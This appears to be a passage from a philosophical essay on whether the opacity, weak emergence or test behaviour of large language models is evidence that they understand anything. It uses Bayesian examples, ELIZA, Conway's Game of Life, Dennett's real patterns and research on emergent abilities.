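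Tully and colleagues suggest that people who know less assume that AI needs human qualities to do human things. If an AI system can predict how funny people will find a joke, they may think it has a sense of humour, while people who know more can see how pattern matching might produce the prediction. The last study supports this. The researchers gave some of its 1,006 participants tasks that seem to need distinctly human attributes and gave the others tasks that don't. For the first kind of task, people who knew less were keener to have AI do it instead of a human (the preference fell by 0.12 points per correct answer). For the second kind, the preference rose by 0.08 points per correct answer.

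This is decent evidence that people who know less about AI tend to find it more magical. It is weaker evidence that they tend to see a mind in it, because the main measures were magic, awe and willingness to use AI, and someone can find a thing magical without thinking that it understands anything. The researchers also measured knowledge instead of teaching it, so some other difference between the participants could explain part of the pattern. In a study of 401 people that measured reported use of AI rather than how magical it seemed, they checked several such differences, including general knowledge and enthusiasm for new technology, and knowledge of AI still predicted use.

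De Santis and Rizzi (2025) make a more direct proposal in *Noosemia*, their word for the experience of attributing a mind to a generative AI system because its answers are astonishing and its workings are hidden. They call the fading of this impression "a-noosemia". They offer anecdotes, including their own first conversations with ChatGPT, but no test. They usefully compare the experience to watching a conjuror, where people know there is a trick and are still enchanted. If the comparison is right, telling people that a chatbot is "just a program" should have little effect, and the impression should fade only when they learn how the chatbot produces the answers that astonish them.

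The ignorance in these studies also differs from the ignorance at issue for language models. A participant who gets five questions out of 17 right lacks knowledge that other people have, but nobody knows the steps by which a large model writes a sonnet. The studies don't show whether ignorance also sways experts, who do well on such tests. And even if ignorance does make people see minds, they might still be right. How far they would be justified depends on what opacity is evidence of.

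### Calculating the effect of opacity

A piece of evidence supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strongly. If U is the claim that a system understands its subject and O is the fact that nobody can explain how the system works, Bayes' theorem gives

P(U given O) = P(U) × P(O given U) / [P(U) × P(O given U) + P(not U) × P(O given not U)]

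Consider someone who exchanges messages with a program and has no idea what kind of program it is. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose she starts with a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.3 that it understands what it is writing about. She reckons that if it does, the chance that nobody can explain it is 0.95, because simple scripts that engineers can explain rarely understand anything. If it doesn't understand, she puts the chance at 0.6, because plenty of programs are a mess without understanding anything. She then learns that nobody can explain it:

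(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 0.40

So opacity can be evidence of understanding, but here it is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Even if every system that understands were opaque, her credence would only reach 0.42, because opacity is so common among systems that don't understand.

People who argue about ChatGPT are in a different position, because they already know that it is a large trained network. Training leaves billions of unlabelled numbers whatever the network has learned. If you trained a huge network to recite a telephone directory, its weights would be about as hard to read as those of a network that had learned to reason. Opacity is then almost certain either way, say 0.99 whether or not the network understands. The likelihood ratio is 1, and a person whose credence was 0.3 stays at 0.3:

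(0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.3

Philosophers of science say that one fact *screens off* another when, once we know the first, the second tells us nothing more about the question. In this case, knowing that the system is a large trained network (N) screens off its opacity:

P(U given N and O) = P(U given N)

Being a large trained network may still be relevant to understanding. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 programs understand their subject, and that the opaque programs are exactly the large trained networks. These include 285 of the programs that understand and 420 of those that don't. Learning that a program is opaque should raise your credence that it understands from 300/1,000 to 285/705, or about 0.40, as before. Learning that it is a large trained network should raise your credence to the same figure, because these are the same 705 programs, and so should learning both. Someone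 who raises their credence because the system is a large network, and then raises it again because nobody can explain large networks, has counted the same evidence twice.

### When opacity could still be informative

Screening off fails if, among large trained networks, the ones that understand are harder or easier to explain than the rest. It isn't obvious which they would be.

Shallow tricks may be easier to expose. If a model answered questions about chemistry by copying whole sentences from a textbook, researchers would probably notice. A model they still couldn't explain after years of study would then be a slightly better candidate for understanding. If the chance of remaining opaque is 0.95 for networks that understand and 0.8 for networks that don't, learning that a network has remained opaque raises a credence of 0.3 that it understands to about 0.34.

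The opposite is also plausible. A general procedure can be short, like the rotation that language models seem to use to add whole numbers, while thousands of special cases have no short description. In that case, a long failure to explain a model would count as evidence against understanding. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the credence from 0.3 to about 0.27.

Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and the two effects could partly cancel. Either way, the argument depends on what happened when competent people tried to explain the network. If nobody has tried, its opacity gives us neither of these reasons to change our minds. A specific result, such as a failed search for memorised text, is much better evidence than the general statement that nobody knows how the network works.

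Screening off can also fail if "large trained network" is too vague a description. Bigger networks tend to be both more able and harder to explain, so among networks of unknown size, opacity might be a weak sign of ability. But if we know the network's size or can test its abilities, this effect should mostly disappear too.

### How explaining ELIZA changed the evidence

Even if opacity itself counts for little, explaining ELIZA made a large difference because the explanation changed how much ELIZA's conversation was worth as evidence.

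Weizenbaum compares ELIZA to a foreigner with a good ear who understands only a few words of English and wants to seem interested. On hearing "I am very unhappy these days", he catches "I am" and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. ELIZA does this systematically:

1. It scans the user's sentence from left to right for words in its dictionary of keywords. Some keywords outrank others.
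2. It tries the templates that belong to the chosen keyword. One of them fits any sentence in which "you" comes somewhere before "me", and splits the sentence into four parts: everything before "you", the word "you", everything between, and the rest from "me".
3. It applies a rule for putting parts back together. The rule for this template prints "What makes you think I", then the third part, then "you".
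4. If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark without specific content or, under certain conditions, reuses a sentence that it transformed earlier.

If a user types "It seems that you hate me", the program replies "What makes you think I hate you?", and the same rule turns "It seems that you florp me" into "What makes you think I florp you?"

The most impressive moment in Weizenbaum's sample conversation with ELIZA comes at the end. Early on, the user says that her boyfriend made her come to the session. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA replies, "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you ..." The program reused her earlier statement because "Bullies" contained no keyword, but the reply makes it seem to have listened and noticed a pattern in her life.

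Before reading the explanation, someone might give a credence of 0.1 that ELIZA understands the user. Suppose they think such an apt question has a probability of 0.9 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't. The question then raises their credence to 0.25. When they learn about the fallback rule, they realise that the program was just as likely to ask the question without understanding a word, so the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and their credence goes back to 0.1. (When they learn that the whole program consists of rules like this, it should drop much further.)

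Epistemologists call the discovery of the fallback rule an *undercutting defeater*. It means that a piece of evidence no longer supports the conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is false. If you think a wall is red because it looks red, then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking it is red, although it may still be red. A *rebutting defeater*, such as a receipt for white paint, is evidence that the conclusion is false.

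Weizenbaum also gives a reason to distrust ELIZA's behaviour that doesn't depend on its rules. He had the program play a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If you mention a long boat ride and a psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", you assume the psychiatrist has some purpose in saying it. The user, he says, supplies the knowledge and insight that the program seems to have. So we can sometimes discount behavioural evidence without knowing the mechanism, by noticing how little the situation required of the program.

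Nobody can explain most of what a large language model does in the way we can explain ELIZA. We therefore lack one possible reason to discount its behavior as evidence of understanding, but that doesn't add to the evidence. Similarly, if a witness says she saw the defendant at the station and nobody cross-examines her, her testimony stands but becomes no stronger. If a model solves an unfamiliar problem, our inability to explain how makes its success neither stronger nor weaker evidence of understanding.

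The model's success may also be weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. When we estimate how likely a model would be to solve the problem *without* understanding it, we should include the chance that it used some trick nobody has discovered. The less we know about the mechanism, the harder that chance is to estimate. But we can reduce it, even if we still can't explain the model's internals, by testing the model on a new kind of problem that a trick for the old kind would get wrong.

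### What a future explanation could show

Turing's remark about donkey-work and Weizenbaum's about crumbling magic suggest that any explanation of a system will make it look unintelligent. A person who expects this can't consistently have a high credence now that the system is intelligent, because today's credence must equal the average of the credences they might have after investigating, weighted by how likely each one is.

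Suppose your credence that a model understands is 0.4, and you expect researchers to explain it. You think there is an even chance that the explanation will look like ELIZA's and lower your credence to 0.05. Then the other outcome has to balance it:

0.4 = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × x, so x = 0.75

So you must also think that some possible explanation would make you considerably *more* confident, such as one showing that the model works out answers about chemistry from a general account of how atoms bond. If you are sure that an explanation is coming, and you can't imagine any that would raise your credence, then your credence should already be 0.05 rather than 0.4.

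The rule also limits how pessimistic you can be. Your credence can't rise above 1, so if it is 0.4 now, the probability p of the disappointing explanation has to satisfy 0.05p + (1 − p) ≥ 0.4, which makes p at most about 0.63. It is therefore contradictory to say that there is a 40% chance that a model understands, but that it will very probably turn out to be a bag of tricks like ELIZA.

An explanation may never arrive. This adds a third outcome, but your possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, must still average to your current one. If there is a 60% chance that nobody ever explains the model, and this would leave your credence at 0.4, then your credence across the remaining 40% of cases must also average 0.4. Those cases could be split evenly between credences of 0.05 and 0.75, as before.

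All this assumes that the explanation reveals something that was already true. On Proudfoot's interpretation of Turing, if everyone came to know the explanation, average interrogators could respond to the machine differently, which could change whether it meets the condition. The rule doesn't apply to a claim whose truth changes in the meantime, just as a shop closing at six doesn't refute an earlier claim that it was open. But few people who think a model might understand chemistry mean that it would stop understanding it once enough of us had read how the model works.

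### How high a credence is and how easily it moves

Even when we don't know how a model works, we still know what it can do, how its developers trained it and how similar systems turned out. So our ignorance of the mechanism doesn't require us to have a credence of about one half that the model understands, or to refuse to have any credence at all, though some people think it does. But it does affect how far our credence could move when we learn more.

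Suppose you have two coins. You have tossed the first thousands of times and found it fair. The second is bent, and you have no idea which way, so you treat every possible bias as equally likely. Your credence that the next toss will land heads is 0.5 for each coin. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, your credence for the first should stay very close to 0.5, because you already had so much evidence about it. Your credence for the second should rise to 11/12, or about 0.92. Philosophers say that the first credence is more *resilient*.

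Equal credences about machines can differ in the same way. A person might have a credence of 0.4 that EQUATION, the program that predicts falls using Newton's formula, understands falling objects. She already knows everything about how it works, so only an argument about what understanding is could change her mind. She might also have a credence of 0.4 that a language model understands chemistry, but one good study might move that credence to 0.05 or 0.75.

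If she had to bet on both claims today, she should accept the same odds. But it would make sense for her to pay for research on the language model and not on EQUATION, and to put off any decision about the model that would be hard to reverse. The best argument for withholding judgement about opaque systems is that we should expect to change our minds about them, though this gives us no reason to lean either way.

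### "It only multiplies matrices"

People who deny that language models understand anything often make the opposite mistake, concluding that a model can't think because we *do* know what it does. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner call this the Re-description Fallacy, and compare it to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

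Every large language model multiplies matrices, whether or not it understands anything, so the fact that a given model does so has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for or against understanding. The same is true of our inability to explain the model, because nobody can explain any of the others either.

Defenders of the argument can correctly reply that some descriptions rule out an ability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* allows that the argument is valid if there is also evidence that a system of the kind described can't have the ability. For example, if a system is a single logistic unit, we can prove that it can't tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Describing ELIZA as a set of templates also supports such a conclusion, because the description includes every step between the user's sentence and the reply. "It predicts the next word" leaves out the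 steps between input and output, and nobody has proved that a system trained to predict words can't contain the steps that understanding requires.

A more modest reply is that the training objective is at least some evidence. A system that learned only to continue text might well have picked up how people talk about chemistry without learning any chemistry. Millière and Buckner list the training objective among the things that bear on these debates, along with architecture, size, training data, behaviour and findings from inside the network. They say only that the facts available before looking at the trained model are often not enough. So someone could reasonably start with a lower credence because of how developers train language models. But they should count the training objective only once, and then revise their credence based on the model's performance and any discoveries about its mechanism.

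We also can't infer much about the finished system from its training objective. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that engineers build and train these models to predict the next token, but observes that users wouldn't be satisfied with just any next token. Something has to explain why the model produces useful ones. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, adds that the phrase "just autocomplete" conflates how developers first train a model with the system people end up using. After training, developers may also connect the model to tools whose results go back into its input, so one base model can become part of quite different systems.

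Lin finds both extremes in publishers' guidance to researchers and in public debate. A SAGE policy describes language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking", as if a system had either all of these abilities or none. Lin thinks it is equally wrong to treat fluent style as evidence of beliefs and desires, and recommends asking which tasks a system can do reliably. That's sensible for a publisher, but it leaves open what a system's reliability tells us about understanding.

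### Human brains are opaque too

Nobody can fully explain how a human brain produces a sentence, yet we don't doubt that other people understand what they say. One can therefore argue that we shouldn't count a language model's opacity as evidence that it lacks understanding.

Turing took roughly this position in the 1952 broadcast. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, his basic message was that we shouldn't hold computers to a higher standard than people, and we don't examine our friends' brains before deciding that they think. He also dismissed some differences between brains and computers as irrelevant, such as the brain's resemblance to cold porridge.

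The comparison does show that we can be justified in attributing thought to something without being able to explain its mechanism. People knew that their neighbours could think long before anyone knew what neurons were. It also counts against the idea that explaining how something works is in itself a reason to deny that it is intelligent. If neuroscientists one day traced every step by which you understood this sentence, hardly anyone would conclude that you hadn't understood it. ELIZA stopped seeming intelligent once it was explained because of what the explanation revealed about how it worked.

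The comparison with brains doesn't make a model's opacity evidence that it understands anything. A brain's opacity isn't our reason for thinking that its owner understands things, and a liver, which doesn't understand anything, is also hard to explain in full.

It is also less clear that the same behaviour is equally good evidence in both cases. The philosopher James Moor, whom Proudfoot quotes, held that I believe other people think because that is part of my best theory of their actions, and that I could come to know in the same way that a computer thinks. But the rival theories differ in the two cases. I know that other people have the same kind of brain as me and grew up in similar ways, so whatever lets me answer a question probably lets them answer it too. With a language model, I have to take seriously the theory that it has seen the answer.

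In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner illustrate this with tests of theory of mind, the ability to recognise that other people's beliefs may differ from one's own. In a typical test, one person puts an object somewhere, another moves it while the first is away, and a child has to say where the first person will look for it. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that the early language model GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on written versions of these tests. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories without changing the kind of reasoning they required, and the model did much worse.

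We can't infer from such an old model's results how current ones would do. But Ullman also argued that even a model that could handle the changed stories might not have a theory of mind, and this argument doesn't depend on the model's age. Psychologists validated these tests on people, and the tests rely on assumptions about how people solve them. A model might solve them differently, for example by combining patterns from the many discussions of such tests in its training data.

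We can express the difference using likelihood ratios. Suppose a child and a model each have a 0.9 chance of passing the test if they have a theory of mind. Without one, the child has only a 0.1 chance, but the model has a 0.6 chance because it may have seen similar stories before. If we start with a credence of 0.3 for each, a pass should raise it to about 0.79 for the child and only 0.39 for the model. These numbers are again made up, but they show that the same test score can justify different conclusions about two systems even though both are opaque.

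Writing new stories that differ from anything in the training data can reduce this disadvantage for models by bringing the 0.6 down. Fairness also requires some allowance for failures. When people make mistakes, psychologists often blame limited memory or attention rather than a missing ability. Millière and Buckner suggest that some of a model's mistakes might not show a lack of ability either, but anyone who makes this excuse, for a model or a person, needs independent evidence that the limitation exists.

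## Separating unpredictable behaviour from signs of a mind

If a large neural network understands chemistry, the understanding belongs only to the whole network, because no single unit understands chemistry. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls this nominal emergence. He points out that being a circle is nominally emergent too, because a single point has no shape. People often say that nobody can explain how a large network does what it does because understanding "emerges" in it, but nominal emergence can't be the reason, since circles are easy to explain.

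Bedau's own notion, weak emergence, is more promising because it does make behaviour hard to work out in advance.

### The Game of Life

His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead. A cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all the cells change together, one step at a time, according to two rules:

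- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

Some patterns in Conway's Game of Life are easy to predict. In a row of three live cells, the two end cells have one live neighbour each and die, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells just above and below the middle have three live neighbours each and come to life. The row becomes a column, then a row again at the next step. You can therefore tell that it will be a row after a million steps, or any other even number, without working through each one. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so after 4n steps it has moved n cells if nothing is in its way.

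The R pentomino also has five live cells, and its first step is just as easy:

```
Start        After one step
. # #        # # #
# # .        # . .
. # .        # # .
```

The centre cell has four live neighbours and dies, the other four survive, and two cells come to life in the left-hand corners. After that the pattern spreads irregularly and throws off gliders. If it kept throwing off gliders forever, the number of live cells would grow without limit. The only known way to find out whether this happens is to run the pattern. It settles down after 1,103 steps. Apart from the gliders that have flown away, it leaves still and oscillating patterns in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

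Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, built his definition on cases like this. Suppose a system S consists of small parts. Its *microstates* are the states of those parts, and its *macrostates* are larger properties that consist entirely of microstates. A rule D, the *microdynamic*, governs how the microstates change. The *external conditions* are the starting state and, where they apply, anything that later enters or leaves the system and the results of any chance events. Then:

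A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if and only if it follows from the rules governing the system's parts and the system's external conditions, but can be derived from them only by simulating the system.

Simulating a system, in this sense, means applying D repeatedly. In the Game of Life, D is the pair of rules, and the only external condition is the starting pattern. The end of the R pentomino's growth is weakly emergent if the only way to derive it is to work through the steps. The position of a lone glider isn't weakly emergent, because a formula gives it.

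Bedau's definition of weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones anyone has found. If someone discovered a shortcut for predicting the R pentomino's eventual behaviour, we would learn that this behaviour had never been weakly emergent. Bedau also imagines a supercalculator many orders of magnitude faster than any human, which would get the answer sooner but would still have to simulate.

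He admits he knows of no proof that the R pentomino has no shortcut, and relies on the fact that nobody has found one. There is, however, a proof of the more general result that no single method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Streams of gliders can act as signals and other patterns as logic gates, so someone could in principle build a computer inside the Game of Life that runs any program. A method that worked for every pattern could therefore also determine whether any given program will ever stop, and Turing showed that no single method can do that.

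Weak emergence is therefore different from opacity. A network may be opaque only because nobody has found a simpler account of what it does, in which case its behaviour might not be weakly emergent. The R pentomino's behaviour is weakly emergent but not opaque, since a child with enough paper could check every step of its history.

### Strong emergence

Other philosophers use "emergence" to mean what Bedau calls strong emergence. Bedau discusses a 1994 definition by Timothy O'Connor, on which an emergent property depends on the properties of a system's parts, but no part has it and it isn't just an arrangement of the parts. The property must also directly influence how the parts behave, beyond the influence the parts have on one another. A glider has no such extra influence, because it affects nearby cells only through the cells that make it up.

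Bedau accepts that strong emergence is logically possible, but he finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and thinks it plays no part in science. He noticed that philosophers defending it kept citing the same few papers on embryonic cells and consciousness, which were by then about 25 years old.

Digital networks are a particularly bad place to look for strong emergence. If a strongly emergent understanding influenced a network's units, some activation would have to differ from the value computed from the weights and inputs, but ordinary arithmetic already accounts for every activation. An emergent consciousness that had no effect on the activations would avoid this problem, but it couldn't be what makes the network's answers hard to explain.

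### Is weak emergence "just in the mind"?

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that a phenomenon counts as emergent only until scientists find the theories and facts that explain it, as Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) recounts in *Setting the Demons Loose*. If they were right, saying that cognition emerges in the network would mean little more than that we can't explain it yet, and wouldn't explain why we can't.

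Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, responds to this charge and two related ones. The three charges are:

- Only emergence with irreducible downward causation is a feature of the world, so any other kind must be a feature of our knowledge.
- When we call something emergent, we are always just ignorant of an explanation that doesn't involve emergence.
- Whether an explanation is complex depends on human abilities.

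He answers that weak emergence is a distinctive, complex kind of large-scale pattern in the network of small-scale causes, and that this network exists whether or not anyone thinks about it. To explain a weakly emergent property, you have to follow the network from one cause to the next, which he calls "crawling the causal web". This kind of explanation doesn't require any downward causation beyond what the parts do. His earlier examples of the genius and the supercalculator address the other two charges by showing that a property isn't weakly emergent just because we don't know a shortcut, and that it can still be weakly emergent if someone works through the steps faster.

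A feature of the world can be defined by what someone can derive without depending on how capable we are. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain quotes the philosopher Alan Baker's comparison with irrational numbers. We define an irrational number as one that nobody can express as a ratio of two whole numbers, but √2 would be irrational however good or bad we were at arithmetic.

Bedau's reply seems right, but it makes it harder to argue from opacity to emergence and then to a mind. If emergence is a fact about which derivations exist, our failure to explain a network is poor evidence of it. If "emergence" only names that failure, we can infer it from opacity but learn nothing new about the network.

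### Predicting a system without running it

Bedau links weak emergence to what Stephen Wolfram calls *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its result than to run it.

Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates a computationally reducible process with bacteria that each divide in two once per generation. Starting from one bacterium, a program can count the population after n generations by adding one for every division, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions. It can also double the total once per generation, so ten generations take ten doublings instead of 1,023 additions. Using the formula 2ⁿ is even faster because it skips the generations in between. A computationally irreducible process has no such faster methods.

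Tabatabaei Ghomi then argues that irreducibility rules out much less than people suppose. Wolfram never made the idea fully precise, and each way of doing so leaves room for good predictions:

- Turing's result about programs that may never stop excludes a single method that works in every case. It doesn't exclude several methods that each work in a broad range of cases.
- If irreducibility means that no method needs fewer steps as the process gets longer and longer, it guarantees unpredictability only in the limit. A rival method may still be faster over any period we care about.
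- If it means that an exact prediction would take impossibly long, an approximate one may still be quick. Finding the shortest route through 100 towns could take 10⁶² centuries even with every atom in the universe as a processor, but there are fast ways to find a good route. Even an amoeba can find one.

Some irreducible systems also become predictable when described in less detail. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2006 that if you merge neighbouring cells of certain cellular automata (systems like the Game of Life) into larger cells, the resulting pattern can follow a simpler rule that lets you predict later states without computing every step.

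This presents Bedau with a dilemma. If "unpredictable" means that nobody can make a perfect prediction without a simulation, every physical system is emergent, since no scientific prediction is perfect. If it means that nobody can make even a good prediction without one, a system can be irreducible and still be predictable.

The first half of the dilemma seems less serious for digital systems than for physical ones. The Game of Life follows exact rules, so it makes sense to ask whether its exact state can be predicted without simulating every step, as it can for a lone glider. Bedau could also accept much of the second half. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he describes a variant of the Game of Life in which a cell needs exactly three live neighbours to be born or to survive. Every starting pattern he discusses soon collapses into a few still or oscillating patterns.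 Anyone who has watched this happen can predict the collapse, but they have to run the simulation to find out exactly which patterns will be left.

Even if you can only find out exactly what a language model will say by running it, you can still predict some things about its answer. If you ask about the capital of France, you can be fairly sure that the answer will mention Paris, though you may have to run the model to find out the exact wording.

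### Emergence without a mind

The R pentomino's fate is weakly emergent, as far as anyone can tell, and nobody thinks the R pentomino has a mind. So a system's behaviour can be weakly emergent without the system understanding or wanting anything.

One example doesn't show that weak emergence is no evidence of a mind, since it might still be more common in systems with minds. But Bedau thinks it is the norm in complex systems, and that even a knife's ability to slice bread might qualify. Among large neural networks, it probably provides no evidence of a mind. Even with an untrained network with random weights, you would presumably have to run it to find out what it did to a given sentence. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, as it is for opacity.

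Bedau says that even if we had good evidence that human consciousness was weakly emergent, this wouldn't immediately solve the philosophical puzzles about it.

Berenstain has a different reason for thinking Bedau's definition is too broad. Many states of the Game of Life are a random scatter of live and dead cells, and these too may be derivable only by simulation. She argues that such states don't need explaining in the way that gliders do, so a theory of emergence shouldn't include them. She therefore adds the condition that a weakly emergent macrostate must also be *algorithmically compressible*, meaning that some description shorter than a cell-by-cell list is enough to reproduce it exactly.

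The standard measure here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the state. Berenstain uses it because it doesn't depend on anyone's interests or, apart from a fixed allowance for translating between programming languages, on the computer. No general method can calculate it, but she thinks each case still has a correct answer.

Berenstain's condition excludes random noise but not the R pentomino. The region where the pattern settles contains 5,559 cells, but nearly all are dead and the live ones form a few familiar shapes, so you could describe the region in far fewer than 5,559 symbols. She calls her condition a very low threshold and proposes it as part of a theory of emergence, not of minds. Compressibility isn't a sign of a mind either, but it might matter which short description works.

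### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses compression to explain what it is for beliefs to be real. He starts with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, but the printer has added some random errors. To send someone the picture, you could list all 900 dots, or say "ten black, ten white, repeated, except for these dots" and list the errors. If there are few errors, the second message is much shorter. With enough errors, it becomes as long as the full list, and the pattern is gone. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

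He then applies this to a chess computer built inside the Game of Life. Judging by an estimate for a similar machine, it would take up about 10¹³ cells, and a screen showing each cell as a millimetre wide would be about three kilometres across. It would look like a haze of dots to someone who didn't know what it was, but someone who knew could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do (the intentional stance), instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Such predictions would sometimes be wrong, for example if a stray glider hit the machine, but they would take far less work.

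This is better evidence of a mind than emergence or compressibility in general, because the short description that works is about moves, reasons and aims. Saying that a glider wants to travel south-east predicts nothing that "it moves one cell diagonally every four steps" doesn't. But it is hard to think of an equally short description of the chess machine that predicts as well without mentioning what the machine is trying to do.

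Similarly, if someone says a chatbot wants to please its users, this should let them predict its answers in situations nobody has tried better than an equally simple description would, such as "it repeats words from the question". Dennett puts the test in terms of betting. He says nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers see, only by selling them, whereas we successfully bet on other people's beliefs and desires all the time.

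Dennett accepts that two patterns can be equally real. He imagines that Jones and Brown each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which theory describes her real beliefs, even if one of the men gets that prediction right. If so, two people who attribute different goals to the same chatbot might both have found real patterns.

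This won't satisfy someone who thinks that behaviour isn't enough to show a mind. Block's lookup table for conversations would also be much easier to predict by treating it as a sensible speaker, and Block would still deny that it was intelligent. Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett discusses, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also appears in brain structures. Dennett thinks such structures are one possible explanation of why talk of beliefs works, but not the only one.

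The pattern you find may also depend on how much computing you can do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines emergence for observers with limited computing power. In one experiment, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the results of repeatedly applying a simple rule to a row of cells. A network with too little computing power to follow every step could compensate by learning a longer description of the structures that the rule produces. So an observer who can't simulate a very simple system may need a complicated theory to predict it, and the theory's complexity doesn't show that the system is sophisticated.

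### "Emergent abilities" of language models

In research on language models, "emergent" usually has another meaning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

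Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that such jumps can come from the way researchers keep score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument: all-or-nothing scores, such as the share of answers that are exactly right, can jump while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that it counts only if every token is right, and that a model has the same independent chance p of getting each one right. Its score is then p¹⁰:

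| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Krakauer and colleagues note that the objection applies to only some of the reported abilities, and that other researchers have questioned how general it is.

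Whether or not the jumps are real, they are different from Bedau's weak emergence. A jump in scores is a difference between several models, or between stages in the training of one model, whereas weak emergence is a relation between the parts and the whole of a single system. The R pentomino shows weak emergence, but it has no score and no larger versions that suddenly succeed at a task. A jump can also occur without weak emergence. A programmer can write a calculator that gives no correct answers until she adds the last line of code, and then gets every answer right, even though she can explain it completely. Krakauer and colleagues make the same point about a program that lacks only its final control loop.

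For the same reason, a sudden rise in scores between one model size and the next isn't in itself a sign of understanding. An 80% score on addition may be some evidence that a model understands addition, but the score is equally good evidence whether the next smaller model scored 8% or 79%.

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) also separates the two uses of "emergence". In the machine-learning sense, emergence is a fact about scale and implies nothing about the mechanism. In what the paper calls the original sense, it is order across a whole system that arises from local interactions among many simple parts.

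Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to call an ability emergent only if they can find a new, simpler level of organisation inside the network that produces it. Their model is fluid physics, where you can predict how water flows from a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. The corresponding quantities in a network would let you predict its behaviour without tracking each weight and activation. They list several possible signs of such a level, including compressed internal representations and using what was learned on one task for another, and say that a sudden change isn't required.

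By this standard, researchers can't claim that cognition emerges in a network just because nobody can explain it. To show that an ability is emergent, they would have to find the simpler level, which would give them at least part of an explanation.

Training makes it harder to establish that a language model's abilities are emergent. Water molecules are all alike and nobody adjusts them one by one, so when they form a wave, the order comes from simple interactions. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" case, because training adjusts each of its weights to fit an enormous body of human writing. An impressive ability might therefore reflect structure already in the text. Krakauer and colleagues don't think this rules out emergence, since brains also take in knowledge from their surroundings, but it means that behaviour alone can't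 establish it.

They also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they define as solving many problems with a few compact ideas, or doing "more with less". A calculator is very capable but can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. In 2025 they considered such intelligence unproven in language models, partly because the mechanisms researchers had found inside them were so complicated. This is a reasonable definition, but it requires a system both to handle new problems and to do so economically. By the working definition used here, a system that drew the right conclusions in unfamiliar cases would understand its subject, even if it reached them inefficiently.

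*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on what changes inside a network when an ability appears, using tasks such as copying a string of characters and completing a pattern. The abilities appeared abruptly, at points in training that varied with the random starting weights. Each time, the network had just learned at least one relevant *attention pattern*, which determines the earlier tokens it uses when processing the current one. When the researchers transferred the learned patterns into an earlier version of the same network, the ability could appear there too. Larger networks learned the patterns sooner and more often. So at least some sudden improvements reflect a real change inside the network, though the change in these cases was fairly modest.

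If researchers know which change to look for, they may even be able to predict when an ability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied *induction*, in which a network that has seen one token follow another predicts that it will do so again. Networks typically first develop a component that attends to the previous token. In 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting points, the order in which this component formed almost perfectly matched the order in which the networks acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). This typically gave 975 training steps of warning, or about 15% of the training run.

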